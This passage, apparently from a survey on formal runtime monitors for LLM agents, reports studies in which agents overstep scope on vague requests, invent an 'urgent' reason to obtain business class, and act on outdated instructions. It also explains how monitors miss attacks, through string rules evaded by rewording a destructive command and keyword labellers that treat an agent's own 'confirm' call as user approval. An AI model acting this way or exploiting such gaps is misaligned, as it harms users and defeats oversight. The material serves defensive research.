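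### RefineAct: from the plan to a verdict

In the third stage, RefineAct intercepts each proposed call and works through these checks:

1. It searches the call's input for risky pieces of text that the LLM listed during planning. Some of these cause a rejection, and others require the user's consent.
2. It finds the plan's steps for that tool. A step is ready if its precondition is empty or an earlier step has established it, and blocked otherwise.
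3. If a step is ready, it approves the call and adds the step's postcondition to its list of established facts. If the step has a constraint or the input matched a consent rule, it inserts a confirmation first.
4. If every remaining step is blocked, it returns the call to the agent, names the missing condition and suggests actions that could establish it.
5. When the agent wants to finish, it checks that the last step's postcondition is on the list.

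An agent that tries to transfer the money before checking the balance therefore receives a message to check it first. The fifth check is similar to delaying the "done" event while something is outstanding, but it covers only what the plan's last step is supposed to achieve.

The risky-text rules match strings of characters, regardless of what a command does. For example, one rule in the paper rejects any terminal command containing `rm -rf /`, which would delete everything on a disk. The rule also blocks the harmless `rm -rf /tmp/cache`, which deletes one temporary folder, because it contains the same characters. It misses `rm -r -f /`, which is as destructive as the first command but written differently. Similarly, a rule that checks for `DROP`, the database command in the paper's version of the Replit incident, would miss `DELETE FROM users`, which removes every record in the table.

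RefineAct also doesn't always block unacceptable calls. If the agent fails to produce an acceptable call in three retries, its last proposed action can go ahead, unless that action is the final answer. RefineAct itself writes the confirmation step into the agent's record, including a statement approving that one call, so its test doesn't measure whether real users would have agreed.

### The ToolEmu test

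Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, an environment in which an LLM simulates the tools so that no real files or accounts are at risk. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored the runs. The share of runs with a safety failure fell from 77% without RefineAct to 39% with it. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 0.8 to 2.0 for safety and from 1.0 to 1.9 for how well the agent completed the task. The average time per task increased from 33.7 to 53.8 seconds with RefineAct.

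The benefit varied by type of agent. "Successful retries" in the table below is the share of returned calls that the agent managed to correct within three attempts:

| Type of agent | Failures without RefineAct | Failures with RefineAct | Successful retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 88% | 40% | 95% |
| Communication | 77% | 30% | 55% |
| Data management | 61% | 30% | 78% |
| Finance | 74% | 47% | 71% |
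| Smart home and robots | 84% | 48% | 51% |

Of the 1,081 calls the agents proposed, RefineAct approved 50.7% outright, approved 21.4% after inserting a confirmation, returned 27.0% for revision, and rejected 0.9% because of risky text. Most of its interventions therefore addressed missing steps or agents finishing too early. In those cases, a plan can help an agent complete the task as well as avoid harm, which is consistent with the rise in both scores.

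It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from formal checking. According to the paper's implementation section, the agent runs on o1, a stronger reasoning model, but according to the experiment section, it runs on GPT-4o-mini both with and without RefineAct. If it ran on o1 with RefineAct, part of the gain may come from a better agent. Either way, o1 wrote the plan, and its advice reached the agent through the corrections. Testing an agent that receives the plan as text, without formal checking, would help separate the effect of the checking from that of o1's advice.

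The scores also don't show how many of the 144 specifications were correct. GPT-4o judged the runs for safety and helpfulness, and a run can score well even under a poor specification if the agent behaves sensibly.

### How often translations are correct

Measured success at translating requests into formal specifications depends heavily on whether a study counts well-formed output or correct output. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. It reports that LLMs write well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were correct on one benchmark. A verifier that works from a wrong specification can report "no violation" for an unsafe plan, which the review calls false assurance.

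The two planning figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024), which asked models to turn English descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A standard program could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's outputs, and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that the researchers had trained further on the task.

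To decide whether an output was right, Zuo and colleagues converted it and a reference answer into graphs, added every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and looked for a one-to-one match between the objects. Two different wordings of the same problem therefore counted as equal. However, many errors came from models declaring types of objects that the supplied rules did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these declarations. The 24.8% figure thus reflects both notation errors and misread goals.

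The usual figures for LTL are older still. They come from *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), which collected 36 sentences that five experts expected to be hard for a model to translate. OpenAI's Codex translated 16 of them (44.4%) correctly at the first attempt. The total rose to 31 (86.1%) after a person corrected parts of the translations in at most three rounds. A translation counted as correct only if it matched what the expert had meant, although at least nine of the sentences were ambiguous.

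Some of the mistakes would matter in an agent's monitor. Codex translated "whenever *a* holds, *b* holds as well" as □(*a* ∧ *b*), which requires both to hold at every step, instead of □(*a* → *b*). With that formula, a monitor for "whenever you email a client, copy me in" would raise a false alarm at the first event that wasn't an email. "Once a happened, b won't happen again" was one of the five sentences that still had no correct translation after three rounds. Many instructions to stop doing something fit this form.

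Newer models do much better on comparable tasks. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) tested translation into signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to the operators of LTL. Its 500 requirements, written by experts, concern cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The four strongest models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, translated 81.4% to 89.0% of the requirements correctly on the first attempt, and 98.0% to 99.2% with feedback in plain language.

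The higher range counts translations that an automatic judge, built from LLMs, accepted after a simulated user gave feedback. Experts reviewed 634 accepted translations and found 629 correct, so the judge rarely accepted a wrong one. The simulated user had an advantage over a real one because it could consult an expert's corrected version of a requirement that lacked something.

In October 2026, Dai and colleagues showed that a recent model can still do badly when the specification is more complex. They asked GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, two smaller, cheaper models, to write first-order logic specifications for programming tasks. Depending on the model and task set, 9% to 49% of the usable outputs passed their tests for both soundness and completeness.

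| Study | Translation | Correct at first attempt | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosler and colleagues, March 2023 | Difficult sentences to LTL | 44.4% | 86.11% |
| Zuo and colleagues, July 2024 | Puzzle descriptions to PDDL | 24.8%; 34.2% with extra training | Not tested |
| Ye and Yin, September 2026 | Engineering requirements to signal temporal logic | 81.4–89.0% (four strongest models) | 98.0–99.2%, by an automatic judge |
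| Dai and colleagues, October 2026 | Programming tasks to first-order logic | 9–49% | Not tested |

The rows differ in language, difficulty and scoring, so they do not form a single trend. None of these studies used requests to an office or shopping agent. Short rules about the order of actions, such as the payment rule, look most like the sentences in the first and third rows. But an engineer writing a drone requirement is trying to be precise, unlike a person who types "nothing awful".

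### Checking with examples and test traces

A translator will sometimes be wrong, so it helps to check a specification before a monitor enforces it. We can compare the methods of checking on one mistake. The user wants to confirm every payment, but the translator has produced ¬*pay* W *confirm*, which requires only one confirmation.

Examples let a user judge a specification without reading it. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs for a request and looks for inputs on which they disagree. For "Find the shared elements from two lists", it prompts the user to accept or reject [2, 2] as the output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. Rejecting it rules out the candidates that keep repeated elements. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, up from 40% without it.

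The same idea works for rules about order. If the translator has produced both ¬*pay* W *confirm* and the stricter rule, a program can construct a trace that satisfies one and violates the other, such as "confirm, pay, pay". The user then only has to say whether the agent may confirm once and pay twice. But if the LLM made the same mistake in every candidate, comparing them won't reveal it.

Test traces can reveal some of these shared mistakes. For programs, Lahiri describes a method that starts with correct input-output pairs and then alters the outputs. A good specification accepts the original pairs and rejects the altered ones. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the common elements of two arrays. Experts had labelled it "strong", but the tests showed that it accepted an empty answer for any two arrays.

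A program could alter an acceptable agent trace by deleting a confirmation, swapping two events or repeating a payment. The weak payment rule would accept the trace with the repeated payment, which would expose the mistake. But somebody has to decide which altered traces are unacceptable, since some changes, such as repeating a search for fares, do no harm. If the LLM that wrote the specification also labels the traces, the labels may repeat any misunderstanding of the request. A finite set of traces can reveal errors but cannot prove that none remain.

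### Checking in plain language

Ye and Yin have software translate each formula back into English for the user to accept or correct. The software is given only the formula, so the original request can't influence the translation and hide an error. In one of their examples, the user writes that a projector blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". The first formula requires only that the blind be closed at some moment in that time. The user notices the mistake in the English translation and objects, and the second formula is correct.

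When Ye and Yin told the models only that the formula was wrong and asked for another attempt, accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points lower than with specific feedback. They also tested the method with people in 280 sessions, which covered 40 requirements and seven models. With the four strongest models, participants accepted a translation in 154 of 160 sessions, usually after at most one correction. The acceptance rate measures participants' satisfaction, and they could have accepted an incorrect formula.

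An accurate restatement can still fail to reveal the problem. The weak payment rule becomes "the agent makes no payment until you confirm", which a user who wants to approve every payment could easily read as requiring approval each time. The trace with two payments would make the difference obvious, so examples and plain language work better together.

The method also depends on careful reading, since a tired user who clicks "accept" can approve a bad translation. When Ye and Yin made the acceptance step wrongly approve 10% of bad candidates, the share of accepted translations for one of the weaker models rose to 92.0%, while the share of correct ones fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. The loss was about two points for the strongest model, because it produced fewer bad candidates.

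Councilman and colleagues try to avoid the second translation by making the formal language itself readable. Their system, Astrogator, covers Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The user confirms a formal query that resembles English, and the system then checks LLM-written code against it. In tests on 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. Those figures measure how well the system checks code against the query, not whether users would notice a wrong query. The approach is also easier with a narrow language, because its designers know in advance what users will want to say.

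### Comparing two independent translations

A system can also check a specification without asking the user, by translating the request twice and accepting the result only if both versions agree. But a model tends to repeat its errors, so both versions can be wrong in the same way. In 30 attempts at the list task, one of Dai and colleagues' models produced the unsound specification eight times and the correct one five times, so a vote among the attempts would have chosen the wrong one.

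Dai and colleagues try to make the model less likely to repeat an error by changing the notation. Their software breaks the model's first attempts into pieces and uses them to build two small languages that require differently structured formulas for the same specification. The model then writes the specification again in each language, and a solver (a program that proves logical statements automatically) checks whether the two versions are equivalent.

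Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share with the same error fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on a harder set. The reduction was modest, but accepted specifications were correct more often than under a simple vote. Still, only 50% to 81% of them were correct under the more lenient of two scoring thresholds, depending on the model and the tasks. The method accepted a specification for only 29.8% of tasks in the first set and 8.8% in the second. The model's initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39.2% and 13.0% of tasks, respectively, so a method that answers much more often than that must be wrong on many tasks.

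This kind of check finds accidental errors but not a misunderstanding that both translations share. If the model takes "Ask me before you pay" to mean one confirmation, it can express that reading in any notation. When the translations disagree, though, the difference can provide a specific question to ask the user. In one task, the program had to check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but the description didn't cover the case where the second word is empty. For that case, most specifications in one language required "false", while all those in the other required "true".

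### Proofs about the rules

A solver or proof assistant can also prove that a property holds for every trace a set of rules permits, which examples cannot do. For instance, it can prove that the stricter payment rule permits no trace with two payments and no confirmation between them. Suppose such a trace were permitted, with payments at step *i* and a later step *j*. Because of the payment at step *i*, β requires ¬*pay* W *confirm* to hold from step *i* + 1. This forbids any payment until the next confirmation, but the payment at *j* comes before that confirmation, a contradiction.

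If the specification contained only the weak rule, the proof of this theorem would fail, and a solver could return "confirm, pay, pay" as a counterexample. This catches the mistake even when every candidate formula contains it, but only if someone thought to check the theorem. Two routine checks require less foresight. A solver can confirm that some trace satisfies all the rules together, which rules out contradictions. It can also check whether any rule is already implied by the rest, since such a rule may be weaker than its writer intended.

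Such proofs relate formulas to other formulas. The theorem about payments still holds if *pay* covers card payments but not purchases with stored credit, and an agent could then spend the user's credit without asking. A proof that the rules are consistent cannot show that the user also wanted a refundable ticket but never mentioned it.

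## What the request leaves unsaid

Even a perfect translation covers only what the user wrote. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context together do not determine the intended sequence of actions. "Delete the report" is therefore clear in a folder with one report but underspecified in a folder with two.

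### Four gaps

A request can fall short of the user's intent in at least four ways:

- The user leaves out a constraint because it seems obvious. "Delete old documents to free up space", an example from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, is not meant to include active projects or files without a backup.
- A term has several readings. In an example from Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, an agent spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.
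- The user forms a preference only on seeing the options. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DynaRev*, describe a user who asks for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston and adds "Avoid overnight flights" after looking at the candidates.
- The user's wishes change during the task, as when someone who asked for a daytime flight decides to travel overnight instead.

Asking the user at the start could establish which quarters they mean or which files must stay, but not preferences they haven't formed yet or later changes of mind.

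### How agents act on incomplete instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what coding agents do with incomplete instructions for maintaining software systems. Its 69 tasks were based on documented incidents, security flaws or tool behaviour; one was to delete stale branches (outdated parallel versions of the code) from a repository. For each task, the environment and the correct action stayed fixed while the wording varied in three respects: how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether the action affected a contained system or a shared one. Each task had 32 wordings, making 2,208 prompts in all. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than necessary.

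The researchers ran five combinations of model and agent software, with no human confirmation of individual actions. The agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, which is the share among runs in which the agent acted at all. The next table covers only those runs:

| Wording | Correct and nothing more | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
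|---|---|---|---|
| Target fully named | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target most ambiguous | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action fully stated | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action least clear | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained system | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared or production system | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

An agent that has to pick "the old one" from several candidates will often pick the wrong one, so some of the drop for ambiguous targets is unavoidable once the agent acts. The more worrying result is how often the agents acted. They did so almost as often when there were signs that a mistake would do wider damage, in 64.0% of runs on shared systems compared with 65.5% on contained ones. The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, are no longer the strongest available.

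*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether agents finished a task and whether they kept its constraints. The researchers took 48 tasks, made the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or left them out, and tested 20 combinations of model and agent software. With full information, the agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and kept the constraints in 98.7%. With the constraints left out, they completed the task in 77.5% of runs but kept the constraints in only 4.7%, and no run did both. The researchers could also edit tool descriptions and replies, so the agents may have had little chance of inferring the missing constraints. A monitor built from the same incomplete request would also have lacked those constraints, so it could have missed the violations.

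Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested agents on constraints they could discover by looking around, for example by checking whether a file has a backup before deleting it. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 simulated scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so the figure doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use.

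### Asking the user

An agent can fill some of these gaps by asking the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes asking for a missing fact ("Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?") from asking for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"). A monitor can use both kinds of answer. The name of the right file completes the specification, and permission to delete is an event that a specification can require, like *confirm* in the payment rule.

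However, agents tend to ask about what they can see is missing. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. They asked more as the target became more ambiguous, but not consistently more as the action became less clear. The researchers suggest that an agent can easily ask which of several branches to delete, but has nothing concrete to ask about when the intention is vague. An unstated constraint may be even harder to notice, because the task looks complete without it. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question the agents asked had brought complete information, the share of fully successful runs would have risen by about 15 percentage points where the goal was unclear, but by only about 3 where the constraints were unclear.

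*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to rephrase 74 tasks in the words of different kinds of people and to answer the agents' questions. Only 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the simulated user had left out. The study also shows that checking a run against a fixed specification can give the wrong result. Some simulated users asked the agent to stop before a consequential step, such as sending an offer. The original checker required the offer to be sent, so it marked an agent as failing if it stopped.

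Agents also ask less often when carrying out a task than when only judging what to do. Pochampally gave ten models short scenarios with a proposed action and had them choose between acting, asking and refusing. All ten asked less often when they had to carry out the same tasks with simulated tools. For one model, the rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models followed explicitly written rules almost perfectly, so the difficulty seems to be deciding when to ask without a rule.

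It also matters when an agent receives the missing information. Gulati and colleagues supplied it at set points during a run. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that learned the true goal a tenth of the way through had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, against 40% if they never learned it. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. Information about which data to use remained useful until roughly the halfway point. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

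Asking more often can also cause "approval fatigue", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer looking closely at what they approve. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the proposed actions may have been fine. The burden grows when one person supervises several agents and has to divide their attention among the agents' questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that an agent can keep looking for the answer while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds one.

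### Defaults from a role or an organisation

An organisation that deploys an agent can supply rules that its users would not think to state. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, derives an "Intent Profile" for each agent from the organisation's policies, the responsibilities of the agent's role, and the developer's configuration. When these sources conflict, the organisation takes precedence over the role, and the role over the developer. A lower source can fill in what a higher one leaves open but cannot permit what the higher one forbids. The user's request is not one of the sources. It may be legitimate, mistaken, outside the agent's job or malicious, so the system checks it against the profile.

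The main argument for checking an agent's actions against a profile of the agent, rather than against the user's request, is that the request itself may be the problem. If an employee asks a travel-booking agent to look up a colleague's salary, a monitor that checks only against the request has no basis for flagging the lookup. It is also practical for people to review a profile, because software extracts it once per agent and again only when the policies or the configuration change.

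Copty and colleagues tested the idea by having an LLM classify 887 synthetic interactions as legitimate, out of scope, deliberate misuse or an attack. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 45% with the raw policies and configuration, and 79% with the profile. Both inputs drew on the same sources, so the gain appears to come from organising the information.

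The objection to monitoring against a profile is that it describes what the agent is for, which is not the same as what this user wants. A booking agent that buys a seat upgrade without asking may be following every rule of the organisation that deployed it. Monitoring against the request also produced more reliable alarms in a test on more than 10,000 agent runs, most of which had malicious instructions planted in tool outputs. The monitors had to detect when such an instruction had succeeded. AlignmentCheck, an LLM-based monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request, was correct in 95.9% of its alarms at a fixed threshold. The profile-based monitor was correct in 75.9%, though it caught slightly more of the successful attacks (93.3% against 91.2%).

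The profile-based monitor separated successful attacks from other runs better across all thresholds, so a different threshold might reduce its false alarms. The test also assumed that the user's request was legitimate, which suits AlignmentCheck. Only 97 of the test runs had no attack, too few to say much about false alarms in everyday use. In another experiment, the researchers used the profile to rewrite or block inputs before they reached the agent, and the success rate on legitimate requests fell from 97% to 91%.

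A monitor can often enforce both the organisation's rules and the user's. If an employer forbids first-class travel and the user wants to arrive before noon, an agent can satisfy both. But suppose the employer's booking system requires a reason for every trip, and the user has written "Don't let anyone learn why I'm going." No booking can then satisfy both rules. Under Copty and colleagues' order of precedence, the monitor enforces the employer's rule, and the user may not find out until the agent has disclosed the reason. Someone still has to tell the user about the conflict before the agent acts.

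### Permitting only what the user granted

A developer can instead forbid every action that the user has not expressly allowed, the remedy that Barke and Murali suggested for the leaked password. One of their example rules is that an agent must not use a capability, such as sending email, after someone has revoked it. With *use*, *grant* and *revoke* as facts about one capability, the two ideas combine into a single formula:

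(¬*use* W *grant*) ∧ □(*revoke* → ○(¬*use* W *grant*))

This is a safety property, and it spares the user from having to foresee each harmful action.

A strict rule that allows only what the user asked for would cause false alarms, because people rarely list the steps a task needs. In the trip request, the user asks for a booking but doesn't mention opening an account with the railway. In 12 pairs of scenarios, Pochampally compared an instruction to take the proposed action with a narrower instruction. For example, a calendar edit followed either a request to move a meeting or a request to review the calendar for conflicts. In 8 of the 12 narrower versions, at least two of the three annotators still thought the agent should act, so a strict rule would have blocked actions they considered acceptable. The annotators were computer-science students who often disagreed with one another, so this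 is weak evidence about users in general.

A grant can also be too broad. "Delete old documents" expressly allows deletion, so the rule doesn't protect the files without a backup. Limiting the grant to one folder would protect files elsewhere, but the user would have to do more work.

### Revising a specification during a run

When the user's wishes change, the specification has to change with them. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, represent an intent as a set *G* of requirements and a change as one of three edits:

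- Add(*g*) turns *G* into *G* ∪ {*g*}.
- Delete(*g*) turns *G* into *G* \ {*g*}.
- Replace(*g*, *g*′) turns *G* into (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g*′}.

A formal monitor can follow the same scheme if it keeps a separate formula for each requirement. To add a requirement, it starts checking a new formula at the next event. To delete one, it stops checking that formula but keeps any violation it has already reported. To replace one, it does both. The monitor will overlook violations if it misses an addition and raise false alarms if it misses a deletion.

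Suppose that version 1 of a rule requires the agent to ask before every payment, and the user later relaxes it to payments of $200 or more. The verdict on each payment depends on which version the monitor applies:

| Event | Version in force | Version 1 throughout | Version 2 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays $150 for a ticket without asking | Violation | Violation | Allowed |
| User says there is no need to ask below $200 | Changes from 1 to 2 | No change | No change |
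| Agent pays $40 for a seat upgrade without asking | Allowed | Violation | Allowed |

Only the first column of verdicts matches what the user wanted at the time of each payment. The user may forgive the $150 payment afterwards, but the agent had no permission when it paid. The trace therefore needs to record every change as an event, so that the monitor can tell which version governed each action. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ mean that version 1 or 2 is in force, *large* that a payment is at least $200, and *approved* that the user has approved it. Both versions then fit into one fixed specification:

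□((*v*₁ ∧ *pay*) → *approved*) ∧ □((*v*₂ ∧ *pay* ∧ *large*) → *approved*)

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a benchmark with changing user intents, likewise judges an agent's commitments by the intent current when the agent makes them. Its simulated users change their intent without announcing it, but the benchmark can account for this because it controls the users. A real monitor learns of a change only when the user expresses it. Even then, the message may arrive after the agent has proposed a payment but before the tool carries it out. A gate should apply the newest version of the intent when it releases the call. The record should also show which version the agent had read when it proposed the payment, so that reviewers can judge its conduct fairly.

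An agent may keep acting on a user's old wishes after being told of a change. Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared eight models on 125 tasks. The models fully solved 57.6% to 64.0% of them when the final requirements came in a single message, but only 18.4% to 26.4% when the user arrived at the same requirements through a conversation with many revisions. Giving one model a correct list of the current requirements along with the conversation helped, but its average score was still only 0.549, compared with 0.778 for a single message. As with Lemkin's code freeze, stating the requirements in the prompt was not enough. In the *DynaRev* tests, five newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, met all the requirements in only 28% to 43% of web tasks whose goals changed along the way.

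Some revisions also affect approvals the user has already given. If the user approves a ticket and then adds "only refundable fares", the earlier approval should not cover a non-refundable ticket. Restarting ¬*pay* W *confirm* at the revision would require a new confirmation, whereas carrying over the old verdict, "satisfied", would allow the payment. Other revisions depend on facts the agent has not found yet. The user in *DynaRev*'s flight example later accepts overnight flights if daytime ones cost over $150 more. A monitor needs the fares as well as the version number to judge the booking, and the fares may change between the search and the payment.

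## Turning tool calls into events a monitor can check

The formulas for the trip request use facts such as *pay* and *confirm*, but an agent's log contains neither. It might contain a call to a tool named `book_ticket`, with a train number and a card reference, and a reply from the user in ordinary English. Before a formal monitor can apply its rule, a component called the labeller has to determine which facts each entry makes true. The monitor uses the labeller's output without checking it.

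### From calls and text to facts

A labeller is a function that takes the run so far and returns the set of facts that hold at the latest step. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines it this way for TRAC, which uses an LLM as the labeller. The labeller needs the earlier steps because, for example, "OK" is an approval only if the agent has just asked for one.

For some calls, the tool's name alone shows what kind of action it is. Free text is harder to classify, and *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to do it. Its system holds agents to a company's written procedures. In the paper's example, an employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. The company requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

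Before the agent's first call, the labeller turns the request into an event whose named fields hold the values Toronto, Chicago, business class and not urgent. When the distance tool replies in free text, the labeller assigns at most one label from a short list fixed in advance, such as "500 km or more". Every step after the labelling follows fixed rules.

The source of a fact matters. Anand and colleagues found that unmonitored agents often invented an urgent reason to get business class. Their system takes urgency from the employee's request, so an agent can't change it by writing a reason. Similarly, *confirm* in the payment rule should depend on the user's messages, not on an agent's statement that the user agreed.

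Some facts are available only after a tool returns its result. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives each agent action one position in the trace and leaves its result field empty until then. A gate can therefore check whether the agent proposes to pay, but not whether the payment went through. Anand and colleagues use separate facts for an attempted booking and a confirmed one. An attempt can break a prohibition, but only a confirmed booking fulfils the requirement to book.

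In tests by Anand and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model, labelled well enough, while models that anyone can download did poorly. One of these downloadable models, with 4 billion parameters, caught up after training on a larger model's labels. They still list the labeller as a limitation of their system because its output can vary.

### One wrong label

Take the rule that requires a new confirmation for each payment. Suppose that the agent asks whether to buy a $94 ticket, the user replies "OK, let me check my calendar first", and the agent pays anyway. A faulty labeller treats any message containing "OK" as a confirmation:

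| Event | Correct facts | Verdict | Faulty labeller's facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent asks about the ticket | None | Undecided | None | Undecided |
| 2. User wants to check the calendar first | None | Undecided | *confirm* | Undecided |
| 3. Agent pays $94 | *pay* | Violated | *pay* | Undecided |

The monitor applies the formula correctly in both cases, but with the faulty labels it misses the violation. The opposite mistake causes a false alarm. If the user writes "go ahead" and the labeller doesn't mark it as a confirmation, the monitor reports a violation when the agent pays. The labeller can also miss a payment, for instance if it labels calls to `make_payment` as payments but not calls to `book_ticket`, which charges a stored card.

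A single labeling error can affect the rest of the run. Under the weaker rule, ¬*pay* W *confirm*, one confirmation makes the verdict final, so the mistaken label at event 2 would leave every later payment unchecked.

### Events that carry data

Even with correct labels, the facts *pay* and *confirm* don't distinguish one payment from another. If the user approves the $94 ticket and the agent buys one for $310, the monitor receives *confirm* and then *pay*, just as it would for the approved purchase. So each event must also include data such as the payee and the amount.

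First-order temporal logic provides for this. It extends LTL with facts that take arguments, such as *pay*(*x*), and with the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). If *x* stands for a payee together with an amount, the payment rule becomes:

∀*x* ((¬*pay*(*x*) W *confirm*(*x*)) ∧ □(*pay*(*x*) → ○(¬*pay*(*x*) W *confirm*(*x*))))

A monitor can check this by running a separate copy of the earlier rule for each *x*. Approving the $94 ticket affects only the copy for that payee and amount. The copy for $310 still has no confirmation, so the $310 purchase is a violation. The monitor needs copies only for amounts that appear in the trace, even though infinitely many are possible. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a language for procedural rules about agents, handles quantifiers similarly, by substituting each value found in the trace into the formula and checking each result.

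Leaving out the data can cause both missed violations and false alarms. In the company travel example, a monitor that ignored the route would allow a Toronto–Montreal booking after a distance check for Toronto–Chicago. It would also ban flights on every route after one check returned a short distance. Matching the values can also go wrong. Anand and colleagues ignore capitalization and surrounding spaces when they compare names, so "Chicago" matches "chicago" but not "ORD", the code for one of the city's airports.

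Payee and amount are not always enough to match a payment to its approval. If the user approves two $12 seat upgrades in one message, the formula above permits the first purchase and forbids the second, because it requires a new confirmation after each payment. One solution is to give every approval its own identifier and require each payment to use a different one.

### Replaying recorded attacks through a monitor

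In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well such rules work on existing logs, without running any agents. They converted recorded tool calls into events and gave these to MonPoly, an established monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, a logic that can also express time limits.

The logs came mainly from two collections, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo contains benign runs and runs in which an attacker has planted instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains 483 attack chains, in which tool calls that each look harmless lead to a harmful final step.

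Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one kind of risky action. With ◆ for "at this step or an earlier one", the rule for destructive actions is:

□∀*a* (*destructive*(*a*) → ◆*approved*(*a*))

The other four cover disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, and operating a device or changing a setting. The labeller sorted tools by keywords in their names, such as "delete" for a destructive action and "confirm" for an approval.

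In the AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). They also flagged the harmful final step in 347 STAC chains (71.8%). But they raised an alarm in 36 of the 123 benign runs (29.3%), and the rates varied widely between AgentDojo's four settings:

| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
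| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 62.9% | 21.7% |

These benign samples are small, but the monitor raised alarms in 19 of the 24 banking runs. A monitor that interrupts most legitimate banking tasks is of little use as a gate. Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for selecting runs for human review. An alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, but some of those alarms may have been about ordinary steps in the user's own task.

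In STAC chain 395, for example, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The labeller dropped the first two calls because they only read data, leaving *approval*(395) followed by *destructive*(395). The approval came first, so MonPoly raised no alarm. The labeller reduced chain 0 to the single event *export*(0), with no approval, so MonPoly raised an alarm.

All STAC chains are attacks, so the monitor missed one when it raised no alert on chain 395. The supposed approval was a tool call by the agent itself, and the tool's name doesn't show whether any person agreed. The number 395 also identifies the whole chain, not the record to be deleted, so one approval would have covered any later risky action in that chain.

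The researchers found and corrected some of their own labelling errors. Their keywords for approvals had included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack", so tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` counted as approvals and suppressed all later alarms in the same run. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack setting from 40.3% to 63.9%.

After the corrections, the keyword labels matched a person's labels for 47 of 54 tool names. Using the person's labels instead raised detection in AgentDojo to 79.9%, but also raised alarms on benign runs to 43.9%. Better labels did not reduce the false alarms, because the main problem was the missing approvals.

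### Why approvals were missing

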